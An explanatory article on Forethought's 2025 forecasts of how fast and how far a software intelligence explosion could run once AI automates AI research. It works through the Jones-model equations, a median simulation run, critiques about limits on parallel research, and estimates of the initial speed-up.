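# Forethought's 2025 models of how fast and how far a software intelligence explosion could run

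## What Forethought set out to forecast

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, forecast how fast AI would improve, and how far it would get before the improvement petered out, if AI systems took over all the work of AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

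AI developers can make better systems by using more compute or by improving the software. Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the effect of more compute with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2, but it could write working computer code and translate between languages, while GPT-2's output was largely incoherent. In these papers, "software" covers every source of progress other than extra compute: learning algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (a shorter, later round of training that shapes a model's behaviour) and scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or work in a chain with other models).

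Better software lets a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter piece from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in the field, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method needs only a third of the compute to reach a given level of ability, a training run of the same size counts as three times as much effective compute as before.

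Forethought measures growth in effective compute in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts recent growth at roughly one order of magnitude a year, with compute growing 4.2 times and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. That tenfold rise is the "year of progress" used in the forecasts. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of it to software, so software alone has to improve at twice its usual pace to deliver one year of progress per year. Three years of progress in one year would require six years' worth of software improvement at the usual pace.

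The years of progress in Forethought's forecasts are based on a growth rate from early 2025, and growth now looks faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter piece is that software efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about fiftyfold a year, though the software figure is little more than an informed guess.

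Software is worth studying separately because AI runs on it. Once AI systems do the research, an improvement they find lets the same chips run more copies of them, or faster and more capable ones, which then work on the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the general idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software so fast that progress accelerates without any additional chips. Davidson called this a "software-only singularity" in a 2023 report on how fast AI might take off.

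Eth and Davidson worry that a software loop could produce dangerous capabilities before safeguards are ready, because it would not need new chips. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have usually argued that hardware would slow it down, since chips take a long time to design and longer to manufacture. A software loop would also undermine much of AI policy. Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or setting thresholds of training compute, and such thresholds go out of date quickly when the same chips yield far more capable systems every few months.

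### Forethought and its papers of 2025

Forethought's *About us* page describes it as a research nonprofit in Oxford, funded by private donors, that studies how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. According to its launch post, *Forethought: a new AI macrostrategy group*, Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded it. They started in mid-2024, building on the older Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. Forethought launched publicly in March 2025 alongside *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a broad paper on the political and technological upheavals that would follow if AI drove a century of technological progress in a few years. The papers on software examine an early part of that process, the speed-up of AI research itself.

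*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* followed within a week. It separates three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and better chips then make better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining raw materials to building and running the factories. The software loop has the shortest delay, because training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. The software loop is also the most likely to be automated early, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can study their own workflows and generate their own training data.

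In that paper, Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop accelerates by itself, rising to roughly 75% with chip technology added and 90% with all three loops running. An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop failed to accelerate, but it would be slower, spread through the semiconductor industry, and need the cooperation of more countries. A software explosion would need only the chips that some company already owned, so Forethought expects it to concentrate power the most.

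Eth and Davidson argue in a paper, also from March, that the software loop could well accelerate. In April, Forethought published *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note in which Davidson answers the objection that a fixed stock of chips would severely restrict experiments. Davidson and Houlden published their simulation in August.

### The argument that the loop could accelerate

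Because training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy, Eth and Davidson infer that a developer who had just trained the first fully automated AI researcher could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. For a frontier model of early 2025, they estimate the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, and they expected it to reach many millions within a few years. They acknowledge that the first systems to match human experts may do so only by thinking at great length. If a system needs thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one, ten million such systems would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect the required thinking time to fall soon afterwards. They roughly estimate that software efficiency, which by their estimate was doubling about every six months, would then double every month or two.

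Two opposing effects determine whether the pace would keep rising after that first jump. Each improvement enlarges the research force, but improvements also get harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher occupies all the available chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of progress doubles the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers, and the next doubling will make it four. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

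| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | If the papers needed triple each time | If they double each time | If they rise by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
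| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |

Research gets harder in every column, because each doubling of efficiency needs more papers than the last. If the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, and progress slows. If the number rises by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Those times add up to a finite total (2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 8), so efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite after eight months. Some limit would stop a real system before then, but the toy model doesn't include one.

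It also leaves out differences in researchers' productivity and any improvement in their ability; only their number grows. To model real research more closely, Eth and Davidson use a single quantity, the returns to research (r), which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement in ability counts as a doubling of software if it adds as much to the AI's total cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. In the table, r is about 0.63 for the tripling column and about 1.7 for the last column.

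Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after the initial jump, but software can improve a lot in the first year even if r is below 1. Suppose software doubles in 30 days when full automation begins, and r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves roughly thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement in leading systems at the time they wrote, including gains from growth in chips, but here the improvement would start from systems that could already do all of AI research. If r is 3 instead, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

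Eth and Davidson guess that r lies between 0.5 and 2 with chips held constant, and they call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". Training each new model takes months, which could hold up the loop however good the ideas were, but they argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, might cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for making the model larger. If so, retraining would delay an explosion but not prevent it. This assumes that progress doesn't require the whole of each gain, and Eth and Davidson grant that r might not stay high enough if training runs kept getting shorter.

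They left the size of the explosion open. Software on a fixed stock of chips must have some limit, and r has to fall to zero as software approaches it, but the paper treats the distance to that limit as extremely uncertain. A loop that accelerated through one order of magnitude and then stalled would meet the definition of an explosion, as would one that ran through ten, though their effects on the world would be very different. When Davidson announced the August paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, he said that the earlier work had not addressed how big the explosion would be.

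### Where the simulation starts

Eth and Davidson use the name ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for any AI that can do all the tasks of AI research. That definition was precise enough for asking whether progress would accelerate, but a simulation needs a more specific starting point. Full automation could mean anything from a company replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system to replacing each with a million far better ones.

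Davidson and Houlden therefore define ASARA as AI that speeds up progress as much as replacing each human researcher in the company with 30 AI systems, each matching that researcher's ability and thinking 30 times as fast. This would increase research labour 900-fold (30 × 30). A company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 AI systems, whose average ability matched that of the staff they replaced, not that of the best researchers. Real systems would have a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from human researchers, so the definition requires only that they have the same effect on progress. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that software progress would initially be eight times faster, a much smaller increase than the one in research labour.

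Davidson and Houlden could have defined ASARA by a different increase in research labour. If they had set it at ten times, the simulated explosion would begin slowly and build up over several years. The model ignores growth in chips, which over such a period would make the real explosion accelerate much sooner than the simulated one. If they had set it at 100,000 times, much of the explosion would already have happened before the simulation began. The figure of 900 is a compromise between these two errors, and they say that it matters most to pick one definition and stick with it. They also run a variant in which the boost from AI builds up gradually over five years.

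The scenario then rests on four assumptions:

- One AI developer deploys ASARA internally and automates all of its AI research.
- People do not hold up the work after that. The developer never pauses to understand new developments, to make sure that the AI is safe or to assess legal risk.
- The compute available for AI research stays constant from then on.
- Past scaling trends roughly continue, so that each doubling of effective compute improves capabilities by as much as it has in recent years.

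Constant compute is the least realistic of these, and Davidson and Houlden call it obviously conservative. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Holding compute constant isolates the effect of software, and any growth in chips would add to it. The assumption that nobody pauses makes the forecast faster. If a company stopped to study each new generation of systems, or a government made it stop, the explosion would be slower than the simulated one, even if every technical estimate in the model were right.

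The simulation produces a number of software doublings, which can be converted into years of familiar progress only if the scaling assumption holds and the link between effective compute and ability stays stable. That link might break because superhuman AI researchers find a radically new approach to AI, or because the current approach stops yielding much soon after ASARA arrives. The model includes neither possibility, and Davidson and Houlden accept that it therefore understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

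## The feedback loop in equations, with one run worked through

Davidson and Houlden built their simulation on the Jones model, a standard model in growth economics named after Charles Jones. In it, researchers produce technological progress, and each advance makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress requires a growing number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the model to the whole economy, where a research workforce growing 4% a year yields productivity growth of about 1.25% a year. Davidson and Houlden's version covers only AI software and adds the feedback loop.

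### The equations

The model consists of three equations:

- Ṡ = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)
- R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)
- L = d × S

S is the level of AI software, and Ṡ is its rate of increase. L is research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and R is the research input they produce together. The constants a, b, c and d only set the initial pace.

Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for this. At the paper's median value of 0.6, suddenly doubling the research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, not twice as fast.

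The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour relative to compute. At the median value of 0.5, doubling labour while compute stays fixed multiplies research input by 1.4. Multiplying labour and compute together assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing compute, which critics dispute.

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The paper's median values imply a β of 0.25. At that value, each doubling of software cuts the growth from a given research effort by about 16%.

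The third equation closes the loop: twice the software means twice the research labour.

### How long each doubling takes

Putting the second and third equations into the first, and dividing by S, gives the growth rate of software:

Ṡ / S = constant × S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1−α))

Compute stays fixed, so the growth rate changes only when S does. Doubling S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β). The time software takes to double is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before.

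That exponent combines two opposing effects. Doubling the software doubles the labour, which at the median values speeds research up by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. But the remaining problems are harder, which slows research by 16%. The first effect is slightly larger, so the next doubling takes about 3.4% less time than the last.

Davidson and Houlden then replace the three exponents with two quantities. The parallel-labour parameter, p, equals λα. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles at once. The returns to research, r, equal p/β. Since β is then p/r, the rule becomes:

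next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The exponent changes sign at r = 1, so progress accelerates only when r is above 1. The value of p determines only how strongly the pace responds, and it has no effect at r = 1. With p at 0.3, the pace of progress doubles once every five or six software doublings if r is 2.5, and once every twenty if r is 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden prefer this form because historical data give a fairly direct measure of r, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. They know of no good evidence on p.

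### The ceiling

If r stayed above 1 permanently, the doubling times would shrink by the same proportion with each doubling and add up to a finite total, as they do in Eth and Davidson's toy model. At the paper's median inputs, the total is about 11 months, and the equations give infinite software at that point.

To rule this out, Davidson and Houlden put a ceiling on software and lower r by the same amount with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. r is half its starting value after half of the available doublings.

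The whole simulation then fits into four lines, which the computer repeats for each doubling i:

```
software[i+1]      = 2 × software[i]
time[i+1]          = time[i] + doubling_time[i]
doubling_time[i+1] = doubling_time[i] × 2^(p × (1/r[i] − 1))
r[i+1]             = r[i] − r[0] / doublings_to_ceiling
```

A user supplies the initial speed-up (which fixes the first doubling time), the starting value of r, the value of p and the distance to the ceiling. Because every later doubling time is a multiple of the first, doubling the initial speed-up makes the entire explosion twice as fast.

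p stays constant throughout, so β = p/r rises as r falls, and has doubled by the halfway point. The model therefore slows down because improvements get harder to find, not because a larger workforce gets more crowded.

### Eight doublings to a year of progress

The simulation measures software in units of labour, so a doubling is any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

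Davidson and Houlden assume that software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. They then halve that to three months, because a developer can use better training efficiency to train a more capable model. They estimate that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies.

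Software has therefore doubled four times a year. Since it accounts for half of all progress, one year of overall progress is equivalent to eight software doublings.

This seems to conflict with a footnote in the paper, where Davidson and Houlden convert the distance to the ceiling from years into doublings by assuming four doublings of effective compute a year. The figures agree once both are in the same units. Effective compute has been doubling about four times a year, about twice from software and twice from extra chips. Each of those doublings is worth two in units of labour, which again makes eight a year. A ceiling 11 years away is therefore 44 doublings of effective compute, or 88 doublings of software.

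The published results fit this reading and rule out the other. If the simulation had counted each year of distance to the ceiling as only four software doublings, the highest ceiling, at 16 years, would have allowed 64 doublings, or eight years of progress. No run could then have produced ten years of progress, but nearly a fifth of them did.

In a smaller inconsistency, the paper also equates a year of progress with a tenfold rise in effective compute, which is 3.3 doublings rather than four. Using 3.3 would lower the median ceiling from 88 software doublings to 73, and the run in the next section would produce about 4.1 years of progress in its first year instead of 4.4.

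### The median run

The median inputs are an initial speed-up of 8, an r of 1.2, a p of 0.3 and a ceiling 11 years (88 doublings) away. The quality of the evidence behind them varies widely. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes an eighth of three months, or 0.375 months (about 11 days). The four lines of code then give the following path.

| Software doublings so far | Years of overall progress | Months since ASARA | r | Days for the next doubling | Pace of software progress (2020–2024 = 1) |
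|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.13 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.06 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 0.995 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 0.93 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| 25 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 0.86 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 0.79 | 12.3 | 7.4 |
| 35 | 4.4 | 11.7 | 0.72 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 26.8 | 3.4 |
| 49 | 6.1 | 29.0 | 0.53 | 94.3 | 1.0 |

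Progress accelerates for a little under five months, until r drops below 1 after 15 doublings. From then on, each doubling takes longer than the last. Three years of progress accumulate in about seven months. The total reaches 4.4 years by the end of the first year, and the second year adds about 1.4 more.

The acceleration contributes little to this. The pace peaks at just under 11 times the old one, only a third above the eight times at which it started. If it had stayed at eight times, software would have doubled 32 times in the first year, three fewer than in the table. At the median inputs, nearly all of the speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research, and the feedback loop mostly keeps that speed from fading for a while. The loop matters far more in runs where r starts well above 1.

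In the last row, after about 29 months, software is improving no faster than it did from 2020 to 2024, even though the AI systems doing the research are by then far more productive than the people who did it before. The falling r stalls the median run a little over halfway to its ceiling, with 39 of the 88 doublings still to come, so the run doesn't get near the ceiling in any reasonable time.

Davidson and Houlden warn that their linear rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might drop much sooner if many further improvements depend on huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips can't run. They might also hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the limit. Rerunning the median case with other rules shows how much is at stake:

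- If r stayed at 1.2 all the way to the ceiling, software would go through all 88 doublings in about ten and a half months. That is 11 years of progress in under a year.
- If r fell twice as fast as the paper assumes, software would double about 26 times in the first year, which is 3.2 years of progress.

The median run loses about a year of progress if the rule is too generous by a factor of two, but it is missing more than six years if the rule is much too harsh.

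Under this rule, the higher r starts, the closer software gets to the ceiling before r falls below 1. If r starts at 1.2, it stays above 1 for the first sixth of the way, and if it starts at 4, for the first three quarters. In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson gave this as a reason to be more sceptical of the largest explosions. If r started at 4 and the limit were 15 orders of magnitude away, he thought there was a good chance that r would fall below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, whereas in the model progress keeps accelerating for about 11.

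### A growth model far from home

Ho and Whitfill, in a post for Epoch AI, object to using the Jones model for this purpose at all. Economists developed it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. A research workforce that grows 4% a year takes about 18 years to double, while research labour in the first seven months of the median run doubles every 9 to 11 days. Ho and Whitfill think it would not be surprising if the equation turned out to be badly wrong under those conditions.

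*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum essay on rival growth theories, explains that the family of models that includes the Jones model treats a shortage of research talent as the main limit on technological progress. Automating research therefore has dramatic effects in these models. In models that follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter, the main limit is commercial. Innovators need a temporary monopoly to earn back their costs, so if new inventions arrive too quickly, nobody will pay for them. Some of these Schumpeterian models treat research purely as capital spending, in which case automating it would change nothing. Phil Trammell, an economist who discussed both approaches in an interview with Epoch AI, considers that conclusion too extreme and thinks the Jones model is closer to the truth if one has to choose.

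The more specific problem is that the Jones model puts no limit on how much research can go on in parallel. Davidson and Houlden do assume diminishing returns, since doubling the labour raises the pace by only 23%, but every further doubling raises it by the same 23%, however large the workforce has become. In the first year of the median run, research labour grows by a factor of 2^35, or about 34 billion. If all of that growth took the form of extra copies, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers would end the year with about a quadrillion, and in the model, doubling them again would still raise the pace by 23%.

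Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, one of the field's most successful researchers, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill conclude that a naive use of the model could vastly overstate how much software would improve.

Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative, proposed by Trammell, in which the current level of software limits how much research effort can be effective. If A is the level of software and R is the research input, progress depends on a combination of the two in which neither can fully replace the other. A simple function of this kind is AR/(A + R). When R is small compared with A, the result is close to R, so extra researchers contribute almost fully. When R is very large, the result approaches A and rises no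 further. A large, sudden increase in researchers therefore speeds up progress only to a limit, which rises only as software improves. Ho and Whitfill note that this model is harder to estimate from data.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, develops the idea further by introducing "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it simultaneously and combine the results, such as the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents. Effective research input is then the smaller of raw research effort and the effort that existing parallelization technology can absorb. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automated research could reverse this, because the number of researchers would suddenly grow much faster than the ability to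 coordinate them.

The outcome then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, an r above 1 still produces an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing continuing acceleration.

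In Trammell's model, an r of at least 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion, but even an r above 1 is no longer sufficient. This weakens Davidson and Houlden's inference from historical data. It is unclear how much this changes their forecast, because the forecast covers only the first year or so after full automation. Three years of progress takes 24 software doublings, and nobody knows whether progress would hit the limit before then. Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question. He also expects a large one-off gain when machines replace people, because new copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs.

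He proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure progress over a fixed period. They could then see at what group size the agents begin to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit Trammell with the related point that a growing population of AI researchers would probably do the easily divided tasks first, leaving researchers added later with tasks that are harder to divide. In the equations, λ would fall as the workforce grew, and p and r would fall with it. The falling r in Davidson and Houlden's model could loosely stand in for this, but they tie it to the distance from the ceiling rather than the number of researchers. If the ceiling is far away, their r falls slowly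 even when the workforce is growing very fast.

The error could also go the other way. In his interview with Epoch AI, Trammell argued that research teams scale badly partly because people communicate slowly and each has only a faint idea of what the others are doing. AI developers could build one mind several times larger instead of adding several times as many separate ones. A fixed penalty for parallel work, estimated from human teams, would then be too pessimistic.

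Davidson and Houlden's later paper with two co-authors, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), extends the same family of models to a network of industries in which research in one makes research in the others more productive. It adds a second, economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. The extended model suits the wider question of economic growth, where the stock of chips can expand.

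### One number for all of software

The equations treat every software improvement as additional labour, whether it makes AI systems cheaper to run, faster or more intelligent. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter who had worked on many aspects of AI software wrote that this felt wrong. The commenter wanted the equations to separate at least efficiency from quality, and perhaps also the efficiency of training AI systems from that of running them, and speed from the number of copies.

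Ho and Whitfill raise a similar problem. Most models of an intelligence explosion describe AI getting more numerous, while most people think of it as AI getting smarter. The difference matters because even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is worth. The returns to intelligence could be extremely high, which would raise r. But intelligence itself has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

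Davidson and Houlden handle this by converting every improvement into extra copies. By their own figures, though, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having each researcher think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, because faster thinkers don't get in each other's way. A doubling of thinking speed therefore counts as about 1.7 doublings of software. A single number can represent all types of improvement as long as such exchange rates stay the same throughout the explosion.

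The model treats gains in intelligence as extra copies, which is a bold assumption. Another commenter argued that a few months into an explosion, the best AI researchers might have ideas that no number of human-level researchers could have had in the same time. Davidson agreed that greater intelligence would probably drive most of the progress. He defended the model because it also assumes that extra copies keep helping without limit, and he hoped these two unrealistic assumptions would roughly cancel out. The second assumption is absurd for actual copies, but reasonable if most of the "copies" stand for greater intelligence and further gains in intelligence keep helping as much as the earlier ones did.

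This is also the best available answer to the objection about parallel work. Most of the quadrillion AI researchers in the median run would not be separate researchers. Trammell likewise treats rising intelligence as a separate way for automation to speed up research, one that his limit on parallel work does not rule out. But the defence depends heavily on how many extra researchers a given gain in intelligence is counted as.

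Davidson's median values imply that training an AI researcher with ten times as much effective compute makes research four times as fast. During the discussion, he checked this using a survey of AI researchers and another forecaster's estimate of how ability rises with compute, and got a factor of only 2.2. He thought the true figure might be higher, because the forecaster had assumed that some of the extra compute would go into making the AIs faster and more numerous instead of more able. The same conversion from training compute to research speed is also used to estimate r. The median estimate of r is only 1.2, so a moderately lower conversion rate would bring it below 1. Davidson and Houlden also estimated r from gains in running efficiency alone, which doesn't require this conversion, and still thought r was fairly likely to exceed 1.

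*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two kinds of improvement separately. Efficiency determines how many automated researchers the available compute can support, and each kind of improvement has its own condition for sustaining growth. If capability fails to keep up, people remain necessary for some of the work and eventually limit the pace of progress. That can't happen in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, which begins after AI has taken over all of the research. If efficiency fails to keep up, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth, let alone accelerating growth. A shortfall in efficiency doesn't show up in a model with a single S if capability rises enough to offset it.

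## The initial speed-up from automating all AI research

The initial speed-up is how many times faster software improves just after a company deploys ASARA than it did from 2020 to 2024. Doubling it makes the whole explosion run twice as fast, but progress still starts to slow at the same level of software and has the same ceiling.

A one-year forecast depends on how much of this path fits into the year. If the other inputs stay at their medians, the first year brings about 1.1 years of progress with a speed-up of 2, 2.5 years with 4, 4.4 with 8, just under 6 with 16 and 6.7 with 32. Going from 16 to 32 adds the least because a very fast run soon reaches the stage where improvements are hard to find. Reaching three years of progress in the first year requires a speed-up of about 5. The one-year forecast therefore depends much more on whether the true speed-up is 3 or 8 than on whether it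 is 20 or 30.

Nobody has seen a company that runs on ASARA, so Davidson and Houlden collected estimates made in several ways. Some trace back to *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of how AI could become superintelligent within a few years.

| Method | Estimated speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Asking five researchers about the overall pace | 10 |
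| Asking the same researchers about each source of gain | 28 |
| Polling researchers about working with less compute | 21 |
| Listing the specific gains from automation | 5 for a superhuman coder, 417 for a superhuman AI researcher |
| Imagining a laboratory with fewer and slower researchers | Large, but no figure |
| Applying a simple growth model | 15 |

### What five researchers expected

The first two figures come from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each as able as the original and 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden later defined ASARA in almost exactly this way. The interviewees then estimated how long it would take to make three, ten or thirty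 years' worth of ordinary progress, though some chose other periods.

| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years | 1.5 |
| | 10 years in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| | 30 years in 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 | 10 |
| | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 | 3 |
| | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

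The geometric mean of each person's first answer is 5. These answers are about AI progress as a whole, about half of which comes from growth in compute, and compute kept growing at its usual rate in the imagined scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore double the 5 to get a speed-up of 10 for software. (Strictly it should be 9, because half of progress at nine times the old pace and half at the old pace average out to five.)

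The sample is so small that leaving out researcher 3 alone lowers the mean to 3.5, or 7 for software. The five also disagree about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expects it to fall from 10 to about 3 over ten years' worth of progress, while researchers 1 and 5 expect it to rise. One interviewee thought returns would diminish once the company had made the easy advances. Another expected a paradigm shift like the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

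Most of the interviewees said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so plentiful labour would not make an enormous difference. Forethought found the interviewees through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

The imagined company also had extra compute for running its AI staff, whereas the AI researchers in Davidson and Houlden's scenario share a fixed stock of chips with the experiments. The interview figures are therefore somewhat too high for the simulation, though not by much if the AI researchers need only 5% of the company's compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume.

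The interviewers also asked separately how much the company would gain from bug-free experiments, better experimental design, smaller experiments wherever possible, and better allocation of people and chips. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the combined answers have a geometric mean of 14, which is doubled to give the 28 in the table. So the same people implied a speed-up almost three times as large when they considered each improvement on its own.

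The direct answers deserve more weight. Researcher 1's four factors multiply to just under 2 and researcher 5's to about 1.5, while researcher 3's multiply to at least 400. An average of numbers this far apart is a poor guide to any of them, and two researchers answered some of these questions only in words. The categories also overlap. Some interviewees counted an experiment on a misguided question as a bug, but better design would also prevent that mistake. The doubling is doubtful here too, because most of these answers were about how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, not about AI progress as a whole.

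### Faster researchers sharing the same chips

The figure of 21 comes from a more indirect argument by Kokotajlo and Lifland. If everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, each person would have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. The net gain would be 30 times the fraction of their normal hourly output they could still produce with so little compute.

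The evidence on that fraction comes from an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers about how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their normal speed, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought frontier research probably depends more on compute than the respondents' own work did. They then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute, and multiplying that by 30 gives about 7.

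Faster thinking accounts for a factor of 7, and having 30 copies of each researcher multiplies that by 3, for a total of 21. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the factor of 3, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6, by brainstorming what the extra labour could do. For example, the copies could watch every experiment as it ran and stop it once the next one seemed more valuable, or put far more thought into designing each one.

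The adjustment from 60% to 40% matters as much as the poll. If each tenfold cut in compute causes the same loss, the poll's median would give a speed-up of about 42x, and its lowest answer about 8x. Most respondents had probably never had to work with a tenth of the compute, let alone a thirtieth.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-up from a more capable system than ASARA, one that matches the best human researcher instead of the average employee. They asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Real companies already employ some of the best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland credited the AI with half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.5. After a discount because copies of one AI would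 share blind spots, they estimated an overall speed-up of 26 times.

AI 2027 checks this against the interviews with the five researchers. Multiplying the 10 from those interviews by the same 2.5 gives about 24. AI 2027 describes the agreement as surprising and settles on 25 for a superhuman AI researcher. But both calculations include the 2.5, so part of the agreement is automatic. The 25 also doesn't independently support Davidson and Houlden's 10, because it depends partly on the same five interviews.

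### Adding up specific gains

AI 2027 also contains a bottom-up estimate. A superhuman coder, in its terms, can write and run experiments as well as the company's best engineer and 30 times faster, but people still choose which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding itself would go about 100 times faster. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to do next. They list the ways in which fast coding would help:

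- The company could give its most important project all of its chips for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times faster).
- Teams could find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).
- Coders could catch bugs beforehand and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Each experiment could test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

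The factors in the list multiply to 5.8 after a small deduction for shared blind spots, and Kokotajlo and Lifland round this down to 5. ASARA can do everything this coder can and also choose the experiments, so 5 is a lower limit for ASARA's speed-up if the list is roughly right.

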